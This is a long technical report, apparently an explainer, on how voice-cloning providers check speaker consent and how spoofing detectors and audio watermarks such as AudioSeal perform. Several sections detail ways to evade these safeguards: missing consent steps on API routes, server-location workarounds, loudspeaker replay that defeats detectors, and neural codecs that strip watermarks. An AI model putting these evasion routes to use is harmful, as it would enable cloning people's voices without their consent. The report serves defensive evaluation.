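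Until August 2026, Speechify checked only the words of the consent phrase and not whose voice it was, so an account holder could read the phrase themselves and clone somebody else. The error code for a mismatched speaker already existed, but the system did not return it, so the check could look complete to customers while its most important part was inactive. When Speechify turned on the voice comparison, it warned developers that they could no longer test their software by reading the phrase themselves and submitting another person's voice sample.

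On September 23, 2026, Speechify switched off the name-and-email route for all customers. It normally gives 12 months' notice of such changes but shortened the period because it considered cloning without checking the speaker's consent "a safety liability".

According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the new consent record contains the reading and the full name that came with the challenge. This is much better evidence than a typed name and email address. But the account holder still supplies the name, and the automatic checks cover only the words and the voice. Like OpenAI's script, the record leaves out the purpose and the end date.

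xAI runs a similar check in its console, the website where customers create voices by hand. The speaker reads a passphrase, which xAI's software transcribes and matches in real time. The software then compares speaker embeddings from the passphrase and from the full recording. According to xAI, the reading confirms both "intent and presence".

The claim that reading a passphrase shows intent is doubtful. The passphrase shown in xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio* is six unrelated words: lantern, river, copper, meadow, harbor and pine. A speaker can read these without learning that anyone plans to clone their voice, and a dishonest account holder could present the task as a microphone test. Reading random words is good evidence that the speaker is present, but to show agreement, the speaker has to say that they agree.

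Runway, which sells tools for generating video and audio, combines the two approaches. For a custom voice, the speaker uses Runway's web app to read a paragraph that confirms ownership and grants consent, followed by some numbers that presumably change with each attempt. The voice must match the sample.

A live reading is more reliable when the provider controls the microphone. In its own console, Speechify requires a working microphone even if the customer uploads the voice sample as a file. Through the API, the customer's software records the reading and sends it as a file, so Speechify cannot tell how the audio was made. Only the phrase in it, which nobody knew a few minutes earlier, indicates that the recording is recent.

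### When the consent recording is also the voice sample

All of these schemes have to link one recording to another, and the link can fail. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, removes the need for this link in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) by cloning the speaker from the consent recording itself. It published a demonstration and code for the method, which it calls a voice consent gate.

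A language model writes two new sentences. One states that the speaker consents and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather or food, and contains a variety of vowels and consonants so that the cloning model has enough to imitate. In one published example, the speaker consents to the use of their voice with a model called Chatterbox and then remarks on the smell of coffee from the shop outside. The speaker reads both sentences aloud, and a speech recognizer transcribes the recording. If the transcript matches the text, the cloning model receives the recording as its reference.

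When the speaker gives consent in the same audio used to produce the clone, the person who consents is necessarily the person whose voice the model copies. No similarity threshold is needed, which avoids the errors that come with one. An outsider can also check the consent easily by playing the stored file and hearing the speaker agree.

The drawback is that the sample is short. Hugging Face suggests about 20 words, which take roughly eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace. Jin and colleagues found a range of sample lengths where likeness stops rising steeply, and eight seconds is near the lower end of it. That should be enough for a usable instant clone, but it is far too little for a fine-tuned one.

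Hugging Face also describes a variant in which the speaker consents to the use of other recordings, such as audio already online. This variant loses the original design's main advantage, because an account holder could read the sentences and then supply a stranger's recordings. Preventing that would require a voice comparison, which the original design does not need and which Hugging Face lists only as a possible future addition. The company also recommends recording directly from a microphone instead of accepting uploads, and acknowledges that someone could use another speech generator to produce the reading. Because the code is open, anyone who runs it on their own machine can remove the consent gate.

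### What Alania-2's error rates mean in practice

PatientDesk AI is unusual in publishing error rates for its check on fine-tuned clones. As Saygili and colleagues describe it, the speaker opens a web page and reads a random Turkish sentence, which expires after 15 minutes. The company's speech recognizer must recognize the sentence, and the speaker embedding of the reading must have a similarity of at least 0.45 to that of the uploaded recordings. The speaker separately consents to this biometric comparison, as European law probably requires. The company computes the embeddings in memory and does not store them, so it holds less sensitive data but also has less material for re-examining a match if someone later disputes it.

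The system draws each sentence from about three million combinations. If all are equally likely, a fraudster with recordings of 1,000 of them would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of having the right one. They would need about 2,100 challenges for an even chance of a match, and a limit on attempts would stop them long before that. The choice of sentence is therefore a strong defense against recordings made in advance, and the voice comparison is more likely to be the weak point.

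At the 0.45 threshold, the reported false rejection rate is 0.5% and the false acceptance rate is 0.45%. What these rates mean for a provider depends on how many attempts come from the wrong person:

| 10,000 attempts | Right speakers rejected | Wrong speakers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All by right speakers | 50 | None to accept |
| 9,900 by right speakers, 100 by wrong ones | About 50 | Fewer than 1 |
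| 9,000 by right speakers, 1,000 by wrong ones | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| All by wrong speakers | None to reject | 45 |

In the second row, the system would reject about 150 attempts, a third of them from honest speakers. A single rejection is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and a provider that closed accounts after one failure would punish many legitimate customers. It is better to let the speaker try again with a new sentence, as long as the number of attempts is limited.

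These counts are uncertain because the test had only 84 same-speaker pairs. The actual false rejection rate could be around 3.5%, which would mean 350 rejections per 10,000 genuine speakers instead of 50.

The 2,460 different-speaker pairs came from only 13 people, who can form 78 combinations of two, so each combination contributed about 32 pairs of recordings on average. The 11 or so false acceptances, an average rate of 0.45%, could all have come from two people who sound alike. If so, the system would reject nearly every stranger but might often accept the speaker's brother or sister, a risk the average would hide. A sibling is also better placed than most strangers to obtain private recordings of the speaker.

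The rates also leave out mistakes by the speech recognizer. If it misheard 2% of correct readings, for instance, the system would turn away about 250 of 10,000 honest speakers instead of 50. Saygili and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but they do report a live trial in which a different speaker's reading scored 0.20, well below the threshold, and the system rejected it within three seconds. The trial shows that the parts work together, but a single trial adds little to the statistics. None of these figures apply to synthetic readings. PatientDesk AI blocks its own service from generating any sentence that a speaker still has to read, but other companies cannot tell which sentences those are.

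### Routes that skip the check

A strict consent check protects speakers only if every way of creating a voice requires it. At PatientDesk AI, a fraudster can avoid the live reading by choosing an instant clone, although the result sounds somewhat less like the speaker.

xAI's console has a check that its API documentation does not show. In the console, a customer cannot finish a voice without the passphrase and the voice comparison. Through the API, which only customers with an Enterprise contract can use to create voices, the one required item is an audio file of up to 120 seconds. The optional fields describe the voice, such as its accent, age and tone. As xAI documents the request, it has no place for a passphrase, a consent recording or even a statement that the speaker agreed, and a successful request returns a voice that is ready to use.

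xAI may vet these customers or require consent in their contracts. Even so, in a dispute it would have to rely on the customer's records, because the request itself collects no evidence from the speaker. The route also conflicts with xAI's announcement of the product, in which the company promises that customers cannot clone a voice from an existing recording. Even its product page offers customers the choice of uploading a recording.

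Older voices are a less visible exception. Speechify left existing clones working when it switched off the name-and-email route, so the only evidence of consent for a voice created in July 2026 may still be text that the account holder typed. Asking for a new reading would interrupt honest customers whose speakers are hard to reach, but without one, Speechify keeps serving voices that would fail its current rules. It could reduce the disruption by starting with the voices that customers use most.

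Location checks can also fail to protect the speaker. Speechify refuses to create voices in some jurisdictions and determines the location from the internet address of the machine that sends the request. For a customer using the API, that machine is usually a server, which may be in a different country from both the customer and the speaker. The customer can therefore still clone the voice of someone in a blocked jurisdiction if the server is in one that isn't blocked.

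When a voice is generated from a text description, there is no reference recording and so no speaker whose consent a provider could check. Alania-2 and OpenAI both offer such voices. An OpenAI customer might, for example, request a calm adult voice with an American accent and a medium pitch. OpenAI offers this feature to all API customers, with up to 100 voices per organization, but restricts cloning from recordings to eligible customers.

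The difference makes sense because a description carries much less information about a particular person than a recording does. But a designed voice can still resemble someone, by accident or because the customer kept adjusting the description until it did. OpenAI tells customers not to request imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters, and does not allow children's voices. It also warns that designed voices may not be unique. A customer can still describe a famous actor's accent, pitch and rasp without naming the actor, and a consent challenge cannot help when the service does not know whom the voice resembles. The remaining safeguard is to compare the finished voice with those of people who have asked for protection.

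### Speakers who cannot read a phrase aloud

Reading tests exclude some people who want a clone and are entitled to one. The easiest to help are people who can speak but have trouble reading, such as those who are blind or dyslexic. The software compares only sound, so they can repeat the phrase after a helper or a synthetic voice. The phrase should be short enough to remember, and the time limit should allow for several tries.

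OpenAI and Google Cloud accept only their own translations of the consent script, and neither offers one in Greek, for example. A Greek speaker would have to consent in a foreign language, possibly without fully understanding it. Random phrases could cover more languages, since a language model can write them, but the provider would also need a speech recognizer that works well in each language.

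Some speakers fail verification because their reading sounds different from their sample. This may happen when a narrator submits studio recordings but reads the challenge into a laptop. Runway advises customers to use the same microphone, tone and pace for both, and ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* gives similar advice. Reading a line twice in one recording can also cause a failure. At ElevenLabs, a speaker who runs out of attempts can try again after 24 hours or ask support staff to reset the process.

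These remedies do not help someone whose voice has changed for good. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), for example, gradually weakens the muscles used for speech. A patient may want a clone of how they sounded five years ago, made from family videos. If they can still speak, slurring may prevent the recognizer from matching the words, and the new reading may sound too different from the old recordings to pass the voice comparison. Lowering the threshold for everyone would let more impostors through. A patient who can no longer speak cannot do the reading, whatever the threshold.

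xAI promotes its service for exactly this purpose and advertises voices for people who have lost the ability to speak. Yet its console requires the speaker to read a passphrase, which such a person cannot do. Speechify allows no new clone without a recorded reading, and Runway makes no exceptions to its spoken consent. As these companies describe their processes, they can serve people who expect to lose their speech, but not those who already have.

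For fine-tuned clones, ElevenLabs lets the customer submit documents and an optional written explanation instead of completing the usual captcha, according to its *Request PVC manual verification*. The company also runs a program that aims to provide one million voices to people with permanent speech loss from conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy. Patients and clinicians can apply directly, according to Plushcap, a website that summarizes company blog posts. A clinician involved in an application could independently confirm who the patient is and what they want.

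An identity document such as a passport can prove who someone is, but not that the voice in an old recording is theirs or that they want it cloned. A provider could hold a video call in which the patient answers clear questions by typing or with an eye-tracking device, and keep a recording of the call as evidence of consent. A home video in which the patient is visibly talking would link the old voice to the face on the call. This manual review takes staff time, and it would need to be at least as strict as the software, because fraudsters will try it if they find it easier to get past.

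Consent is simpler to collect while the speaker can still talk. OpenAI's reusable consent recording helps patients with an early diagnosis, because one reading can support new cloning attempts after their speech has declined. Speechify's single-use phrase protects better against misuse, but a patient who wanted a better clone later would have to read a new phrase, and by then they might be unable to.

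## Detecting replayed and synthetic consent recordings

A consent challenge tests the words and the voice, but audio can pass both tests even when the speaker is absent. A fraudster might play back a genuine recording or generate the phrase with another company's cloning system. They might also read the phrase themselves while voice conversion software makes them sound like the speaker. The audio can reach the provider as a file or as sound played into a microphone.

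Requiring the speaker to read a random phrase stops most playback, because anyone else is unlikely to have a recording of it. Without a random phrase, even a requirement to record live is weak. Consumer Reports got past one company's requirement by playing back old audio. But a random phrase does little against generated speech, because a cloning system can produce any phrase.

*Deepfake Voice Command Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems* (Micheletto, Orru and colleagues, 2025) measured how often clones pass a voice match. The researchers recorded 30 Italian speakers saying short commands such as "confirm" and "delete", then made clones of them. Two openly available speaker verification systems, set to accept 99% of genuine commands, also accepted about 94% of the cloned ones. When the researchers added a speech recognizer and allowed at most one wrong letter in its transcript,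 about half of the clones still passed, while acceptance of genuine commands fell to 67%.

Recognizers often mishear single words, so a check that uses a full sentence should be easier for honest speakers to pass. It would probably be easier for clones to pass too. According to Saygili and colleagues, Alania-2's instant clones skip only 0.18% of words when the reference recording is clean.

### How a spoofing detector works

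A spoofing detector takes one recording and returns a score for how likely the speech is to be genuine. It does not need the speaker's identity.

A detector first turns the sound into numbers. Older detectors use a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Most of the best current ones use a large network such as wav2vec 2.0, which has learned general patterns of speech from unlabeled recordings. A smaller network then reduces these numbers to a single score. Developers train the detector on recordings labeled as genuine or fake, often adding noise, echo and compression so that it works better on poor-quality sound. Many developers also average the scores of several detectors.

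A detector learns whatever separates the genuine recordings from the fake ones in its training data. This may be a faint trace of the software that produced the waveform, which another generator might not leave, or something unrelated to fakery. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) warn in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* that genuine and fake speech have different background noise in some older collections, so detectors trained on them learn to treat bad sound quality as a sign of a fake.

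Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are the same. At an equal error rate of 3%, a detector rejects 3% of genuine recordings and accepts 3% of fakes. The figure makes detectors easy to compare, but researchers find the threshold using labels that show which recordings are fake, and a provider does not have those labels for the recordings it receives.

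A speaker verification model can also catch some fakes by itself. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) tested one that had never been trained on fake speech. A genuine recording scored higher than a fake 91% of the time on clips of celebrities and politicians, and 98% of the time on video calls with 46 people. For the calls, the model had about two minutes of verified speech from each person, but in a consent check, the only recording available for comparison may come from the account holder, whose honesty is in question.

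### Scoring the voice match and the detector together

The simplest way to combine the two checks is to require a recording to pass both. A provider can also average the two scores, take the lower one, or train a single network to do both checks. Whichever method the provider uses, the system should accept the right speaker and reject other people and fakes.

It is possible to treat other people and fakes as one group and calculate a single equal error rate. As *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) points out, this ignores how common each kind of attempt is and how much each error costs. A measure introduced in *a-DCF* (2024), short for architecture-agnostic detection cost function, includes both:

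a-DCF = α × P_miss + (1 − γ) × P_other + γ × P_fake

P_miss is the false rejection rate for right speakers. P_other is the false acceptance rate for other people using their own voices, and P_fake is the same rate for fakes. The weights depend on the assumed share of each kind of attempt, π, and the cost of each error, C:

α = (C_miss × π_right) / (C_other × π_other + C_fake × π_fake)

γ = (C_fake × π_fake) / (C_other × π_other + C_fake × π_fake)

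ASVspoof 5, the main public challenge for these systems, assumed that 94.05% of attempts come from the right speaker, 0.95% from other people and 5% from fakes. It weighted a wrong acceptance ten times as heavily as a wrong rejection. This makes α, the weight on rejecting the right speaker, about 1.58 and γ, the weight on accepting fakes, about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a system that accepts everyone scores 1. A hypothetical system that rejects the right speaker 3% of the time and accepts 1% of other people and 5% of fakes scores 0.047 + 0.002 + 0.042, or about 0.09.

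A consent check probably needs different error weights. A rejected speaker can usually read another phrase, while a wrongly approved clone may stay in use for years. If a wrong acceptance counts 100 times as much as a wrong rejection, α falls to 0.16. The same system then scores about 0.05, with nearly nine-tenths of that from accepted fakes, so a stricter threshold would make sense even though it would turn away more honest speakers.

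### What ASVspoof 5 found

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of a challenge with 53 teams, and a longer analysis followed in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026). The recordings came from almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks in English on their own equipment. The detection test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, made by 16 methods absent from the training data. Seven of these methods added distortions designed to mislead the detector, the voice-matching system or both.

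Teams could enter with only the training data supplied, or also use outside data and pretrained networks:

| Test | Starting point | Best with supplied data | Best with outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, equal error rate | 29.12% (best baseline detector) | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Voice match and detector, a-DCF | 0.6869 (voice match alone) | 0.2814 | 0.0756 |

The voice match had an equal error rate of only 5% when every speaker was genuine. Its poor score in the table comes mostly from fake recordings, so adding a detector is worthwhile.

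The averages include some weak results. The winning team's report, *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024), gives an a-DCF of 0.1974 for fakes from YourTTS, a cloning model that anyone can download, which is more than twice the team's overall score.

The results in the table also assume an ideal threshold, chosen after the test. At the threshold the organizers set in advance, about −0.64, the best detector would have accepted every recording, including the fakes, because its scores ran from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues showed that converting each score y to log(y/(1 − y)) puts the scores on the right scale and fixes most of the problem. A provider that installs a detector without adjusting the threshold using its own recordings could make the same mistake and not notice, because no honest customer would complain.

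Detectors that do well on one collection of recordings often do much worse on others. Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best detectors that used outside data on samples from five other collections. On ASVspoof 5, the detectors' equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3%. On the other collections, 19 of the 20 error rates were above 10%, and the highest was 26.6%. Some of the fakes in those collections date from 2015, so a detector that handles recent fakes can still miss old ones.

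### New generators

A provider cannot know which cloning system a fraudster will use. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unfamiliar generation methods the hardest problem in the field, including ones whose speech does not sound good. In ASVspoof 5, the hardest fakes for detectors trained only on the supplied data came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech.

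Tests during development can overstate a detector's accuracy. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), one detector had an equal error rate of 0.34% on ASVspoof 5's development recordings but 4.75% on the final test, which had different generators and added compression. The best detector in those experiments reached 4.17%, which did not beat the challenge winner.

Free detectors may do much worse on current fakes. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors correctly classified only 48% to 63% of clips in a recent benchmark, where guessing would get about half right. It attributes this to training data made with generators from 2018 and earlier. Neural Defend sells a competing product, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the ASVspoof 5 results on other collections support the same conclusion.

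### Fakes played through a loudspeaker

Playing a fake aloud and recording it again can remove the traces that a detector relies on. Müller and colleagues did this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, in six languages. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. At its normal threshold, it missed between 34% and 59% of the replayed fakes, depending on the generator. Adding ordinary noise to the original files had little effect, so the loudspeaker and the room seem to hide the traces.

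Training the detector with simulated echo reduced the error to about 11%. But the echo patterns came from the same rooms and devices as the test, so a provider will probably get worse results in rooms that weren't in its detector's training data.

The detector still accepted about 98% of genuine speech after replay. That is a good result for most uses, but in a consent check a replayed genuine recording is also an attack. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector better suited to this purpose. It tests separately whether a human produced the speech and whether a loudspeaker played it, and accepts only live human speech as genuine. To help detect loudspeaker playback, it measures fine details of the sound, such as how a loudspeaker weakens high frequencies.

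On EchoFake, a public collection, this detector had an equal error rate of 3.05% under conditions absent from training, compared with 11.86% for an earlier detector. He and colleagues also made a Chinese collection of about 185,000 replayed fakes, using 22 generators and 90 combinations of devices. The detector labeled 96.95% of clips correctly when only the generator was new, 83% when only the devices were new, and 73.75% when both were. Some of these errors would be harmless, because a provider would reject a clip labeled as either a replayed fake or a direct one. Even so, the results suggest that a new loudspeaker or microphone can be a bigger problem than a new generator.

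### Phone lines and compression

Phone and internet services compress speech, which can remove evidence of a fake or make genuine speech look fake. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a small detector that uses 36 measurements of each recording. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from that in its training data. The error rate of a version with only the four most stable measurements rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it was higher to begin with.

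Newer compression methods use neural networks to rebuild the sound, much as speech generators do. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that conventional formats such as MP3 weaken detection moderately and neural formats weaken it much more. In ASVspoof 5, a neural method called EnCodec also weakened detection the most, followed by formats with the narrow frequency range of a telephone call.

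The type of error depends on the codec. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that EnCodec at low data rates mainly made detectors worse at recognizing genuine speech, while X-Codec caused more errors on fakes. An honest speaker on a poor connection could therefore fail the check. A narrowband telephone call also carries nothing above 4 kHz, where He and colleagues saw the clearest differences between loudspeakers. Both problems make a phone call a poor way to collect a consent reading.

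### What the other defenses rule out

Since detectors miss some fakes, a provider can also make fakes harder to produce or submit:

| Defense | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Fakes that take longer to prepare than the time limit | Speech generated in seconds |
| Unpredictable phrase | Recordings made in advance | New speech in the speaker's voice |
| Recording in the provider's own app | Ordinary file uploads | Sound played into the microphone, or a tampered device |
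| Video of the reading | Fakes with sound only | Fake video with matching lip movements |
| Identity document | Invented names | A real document presented with a cloned voice |
| Refusing to generate pending phrases | Fakes made with the provider's own service | Fakes made anywhere else |

Expiry adds little protection against cloning, because a modern system can generate a sentence in seconds. Even cutting the limit from Alania-2's 15 minutes to one would inconvenience slow readers and still leave plenty of time to generate a cloned recording.

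Recording in the provider's own app is more useful, because it avoids unknown compression and forces most fraudsters to play a fake through a loudspeaker. But the detector must be trained on replayed speech, because Müller and colleagues' results show that the loudspeaker could help the fraudster if the detector was trained only on digital fakes. According to *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025), recording with several microphones makes replays easier to detect, although unfamiliar rooms remain difficult. PatientDesk AI records Alania-2's readings in a web browser, which generally gives a company less control over the device than an app would.

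Video can tie an identity document to a voice if it shows the person on the document reading the random phrase. A fraudster would then have to fake the face and voice together, which is harder but not impossible.

PatientDesk AI refuses to generate pending challenge sentences, so a customer can't make an instant clone with its service and use that to approve a fine-tuned one. The rule barely affects honest customers, who are unlikely to need one of the few pending sentences, but it doesn't stop anyone from generating them with another company's system. Providers could share lists of pending phrases in a protected form, but people could still generate the phrases with downloaded models.

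Human reviewers are not a reliable backup if they have only the audio. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 speech systems and identified 71.2% of fakes. They recognized only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in 2021, apparently because people have become more suspicious. A study cited by Sun and colleagues found that giving listeners examples of fakes helps only slightly. Reviewers are more useful when they question the speaker on a video call than when they listen to a file.

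### The cost to honest speakers

Fraud is probably rare, so most people a detector rejects will be honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings are fake. A detector with both error rates at 3% would catch 97 of them but reject 297 genuine readings. At 15%, a plausible rate for unfamiliar conditions, it would catch 85 fakes and reject 1,485 genuine readings.

Allowing retries after a rejection helps honest speakers, but it also gives fraudsters more chances to pass. If attempts were independent, a fake with a 3% chance of passing each time would have an almost 9% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. However, the errors probably aren't independent. If a speaker's microphone or way of speaking confuses the detector, it may reject them every time.

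These errors may affect some groups more than others, but published error rates for different accents or speech disabilities are hard to find. ASVspoof 5 used only English, and Wang and colleagues warn that detection may be worse in languages absent from training. Micheletto and colleagues ran a standard detector on their Italian speakers without adapting it, and it rejected 40% of genuine recordings. Language may be part of the reason, but the recordings were also very short and came from phones, so the test doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Slurred or strained speech could cause similar problems because detectors are trained mostly on recordings of fluent readers. A provider should measure rejection rates for each group it serves and offer another way to verify consent to anyone who fails repeatedly.

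As detectors get better at recognizing synthetic speech, they will reject more consent recordings from people who speak through a speech-generating device, even though their consent is real. Gerstner explicitly leaves this case out of the experiments. These speakers need a manual review instead.

The stronger defenses also collect more personal data. Video and identity documents add a face, a legal name and often a date of birth to the voice recording, whereas a spoofing detector does not need to identify anyone. Keeping less of this data limits the damage from a leak. PatientDesk AI, for example, deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training a clone. But a provider that also deletes the consent reading cannot retest it when a better detector becomes available.

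## Watermarks and records that trace speech to a consent

Some false consents will pass every check, and an account holder can misuse a genuine one. When a suspicious clip turns up, the provider has to find out whether its service generated the clip, in whose voice, for which account and with what permission. It can start by checking for a watermark, a signal hidden in the audio that a matching detector can find. A watermark exists only once speech has been generated, so it cannot stop anyone from creating a clone, but it can help the provider trace a clip, ask platforms to remove it and close the account responsible.

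Watermarks also identify speech only from services that add them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model such as Qwen3-TTS can skip the watermark, so an unmarked recording may still be synthetic.

### How AudioSeal works

AudioSeal, a watermarking system from Meta and the French institute Inria, is the usual point of comparison in recent tests. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes its two neural networks, a generator and a detector, which were trained together. The generator takes finished speech, s, and computes a faint waveform, δ, of the same length. The marked speech is s + δ. Because the generator works on finished audio, a provider can use it with any cloning model.

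The detector gives each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio a score between 0 and 1. A clip counts as marked if its average score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. The individual scores also show where the mark is, which helps if someone splices a cloned sentence into a genuine interview. When only one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the section AudioSeal identified scored 0.99 out of 1 for overlap with the true one. WavMark, an earlier system that hides its message in one-second blocks, scored 0.35.

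San Roman and colleagues trained the networks on one-second excerpts from 4,500 hours of speech. After the generator marks an excerpt, the training software picks five tenth-of-a-second windows. In each window it restores the unmarked audio (40% of the time), inserts silence (20%), inserts another recording (20%) or changes nothing (20%). The detector therefore has to learn exactly where the mark begins and ends. The software then applies an edit such as noise, echo or MP3 compression, more often choosing edits that the detector handles badly.

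Training adjusts both networks to reduce six penalties, or losses:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wrong scores for individual samples | 10 |
| Loudness | A mark that is loud compared with the speech around it | 10 |
| Adversarial | Differences that let another network tell marked speech from the original | 4 |
| Spectrogram | Changes in how much energy the speech has at each frequency | 2 |
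| Message | Wrong bits in the hidden message | 1 |
| Size | The overall strength of the mark | 0.1 |

The detection loss is −log(score) for a marked sample and −log(1 − score) for an unmarked one, averaged over the excerpt. A marked sample has a loss of about 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1.

The loudness loss relies on auditory masking, the tendency of people not to hear a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and a similar pitch. The software divides the speech and the mark into frequency bands and short windows, and computes a difference for each:

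l = loudness(δ) − loudness(s)

The loss is a weighted average of these differences, and the weights rise steeply with l. If the mark is 40 decibels quieter than the speech in one window and 10 decibels quieter in another, nearly all the penalty comes from the second window. Training thus pushes the mark into places where the speech covers it.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message. For each bit position, the generator has learned one list of numbers for 0 and another for 1. It adds up the 16 lists for the message's bits and uses the sum in its calculation at every time step, so the message runs through the whole recording. The detector produces 16 extra values for each audio sample and averages each value over the marked part to recover the bits. The message is optional, according to AudioSeal's page on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. Without a message, the detector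 can show that the speech is marked but not which voice or account it came from.

### What a 16-bit message can identify

A 16-bit watermark can carry 65,536 different messages, so a provider can use it to identify that many voices or that many consent records. The provider cannot safely reuse a deleted voice's message, because old clips stay in circulation. A service that created 1,000 voices a week would run out of messages in about 15 months.

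The provider should also assign messages in order rather than at random. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, gave random AudioSeal messages to 200 recordings, and two got the same message. The chance of at least one duplicate among 200 random messages is about 26%, and it reaches 50% at about 300.

A single misread bit turns one watermark message into another, which may belong to someone else. San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on five-second clips after a range of edits, with 10,000 possible identities. It detected the watermark and matched it to the right identity in 56.4% of the clips. It matched nearly 12% of the detected clips to the wrong identity. A provider could reduce such errors by using some of the watermark's bits for error correction. A standard code with 11 bits for the identity and five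 for checking can correct any single wrong bit, but it leaves only 2,048 possible identities.

A lookup table avoids the limit. The message is a row number, and the row can hold as much information as the provider needs, including the names of several voices. With a million voices, about 15 would share each message. The provider would read the message from a clip and compare the clip's speaker embedding with those of the 15 candidates. If this comparison had the 0.45% false acceptance rate that Saygili and colleagues report, the 14 or so wrong candidates would produce a false match about 6% of the time. Comparing the clip with all million voices would produce about 4,500 false matches.

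The method fails if two clones of the same person's voice share a message. An actor may have agreed to separate clones for two game studios, and comparing voices cannot show which studio made a clip. The provider should give such clones different messages.

*MerkleSpeech* (2026) adds a digital signature to the lookup. The software decodes a message from a two-second chunk of speech, finds the corresponding record and checks its signature. It decoded 694 of 695 unedited chunks, and none of 1.5 million unmarked examples passed all the checks. One version also compares a fingerprint of the audio with the signed record, which should reveal when someone has copied a valid message onto a different recording.

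### Compression and neural codecs

AudioSeal's mark survives ordinary compression well. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied ten kinds of processing to 46 clips, including MP3 and AAC compression, added noise and changes of sampling rate. On average, the detector recovered the entire message 98% of the time. *DuraMark* (2026) found that two speech-denoising programs did not remove AudioSeal, WavMark or Timbre watermarks.

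For telephone use, the provider has to choose AudioSeal's base model over its streaming model. The streaming model can mark speech as a service generates it, but it puts most of the mark's energy between about 4 and 6 kHz, too high for a narrowband call to carry. When Kazempourradi and colleagues limited audio to the narrowband range, the streaming model's bits were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while the base model's were right 99.9% of the time. A company that builds telephone assistants might well pick the streaming model for its speed and lose the mark on every narrowband call.

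Neural codecs such as EnCodec are much more damaging. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested 1,000 recordings with each detector set to flag 1% of unmarked speech. The table includes a new system that Juvela trained on audio from two neural codecs:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
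| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec, 12 kbit/s | 99.2% | 2.5% | 97.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| Four other neural codecs | 0.9–2.2% | 0.2–2.2% | 62.6–83.6% |

A detection rate near 1% means the detector found essentially nothing, since it flags unmarked speech just as often. Juvela's system does much better on neural codecs but worse on MP3 and echo. Its watermark also carries no message, so it could not link a clip to a voice.

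Other tests give different numbers for the same codecs. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that AudioSeal's detection rate after the DAC codec ranged from 55% to 91%, depending on the codec's settings, whereas Juvela measured 100%. A claim that a watermark survives a codec therefore means little without the codec's settings and the detector's threshold.

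### False detections

The threshold matters because compression can also cause a detector to flag unmarked speech as marked. San Roman and colleagues reported that AudioSeal detected 98% of marked clips after EnCodec compression. *KeyBound* (2026) measured 85%, but at that threshold the detector flagged 58% of unmarked clips after the same compression. When the threshold was corrected for these false positives, the detector caught only 9% of marked clips.

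KeyBound is a competing watermark, but tests of another system found the same weakness. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that AudioSeal flagged 46% to 75% of unmarked synthetic speech as watermarked after eight passes through EnCodec. Few clips go through that many passes, but the detector's threshold was also unreliable on recordings of human speech.

Kazempourradi and colleagues saw no false detections in their 46 clips, but with so few clips, the true rate could still be as high as 7.7%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need 3,688 independent clips without a false detection. San Roman and colleagues point out that even at a rate of 0.1%, a platform that scanned a billion clips a day would have a million false alarms to review.

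A provider investigating a single complaint can more easily catch a false detection, because it can check the detected message against its table of assigned messages. If it has assigned only 1,000 messages and a false detection produces random bits, the chance that those bits match a voice in the table is about 1.5%. If it has assigned every possible message, the bits will always match a voice, and the check can't catch the error.

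### Re-recording, removal and forgery

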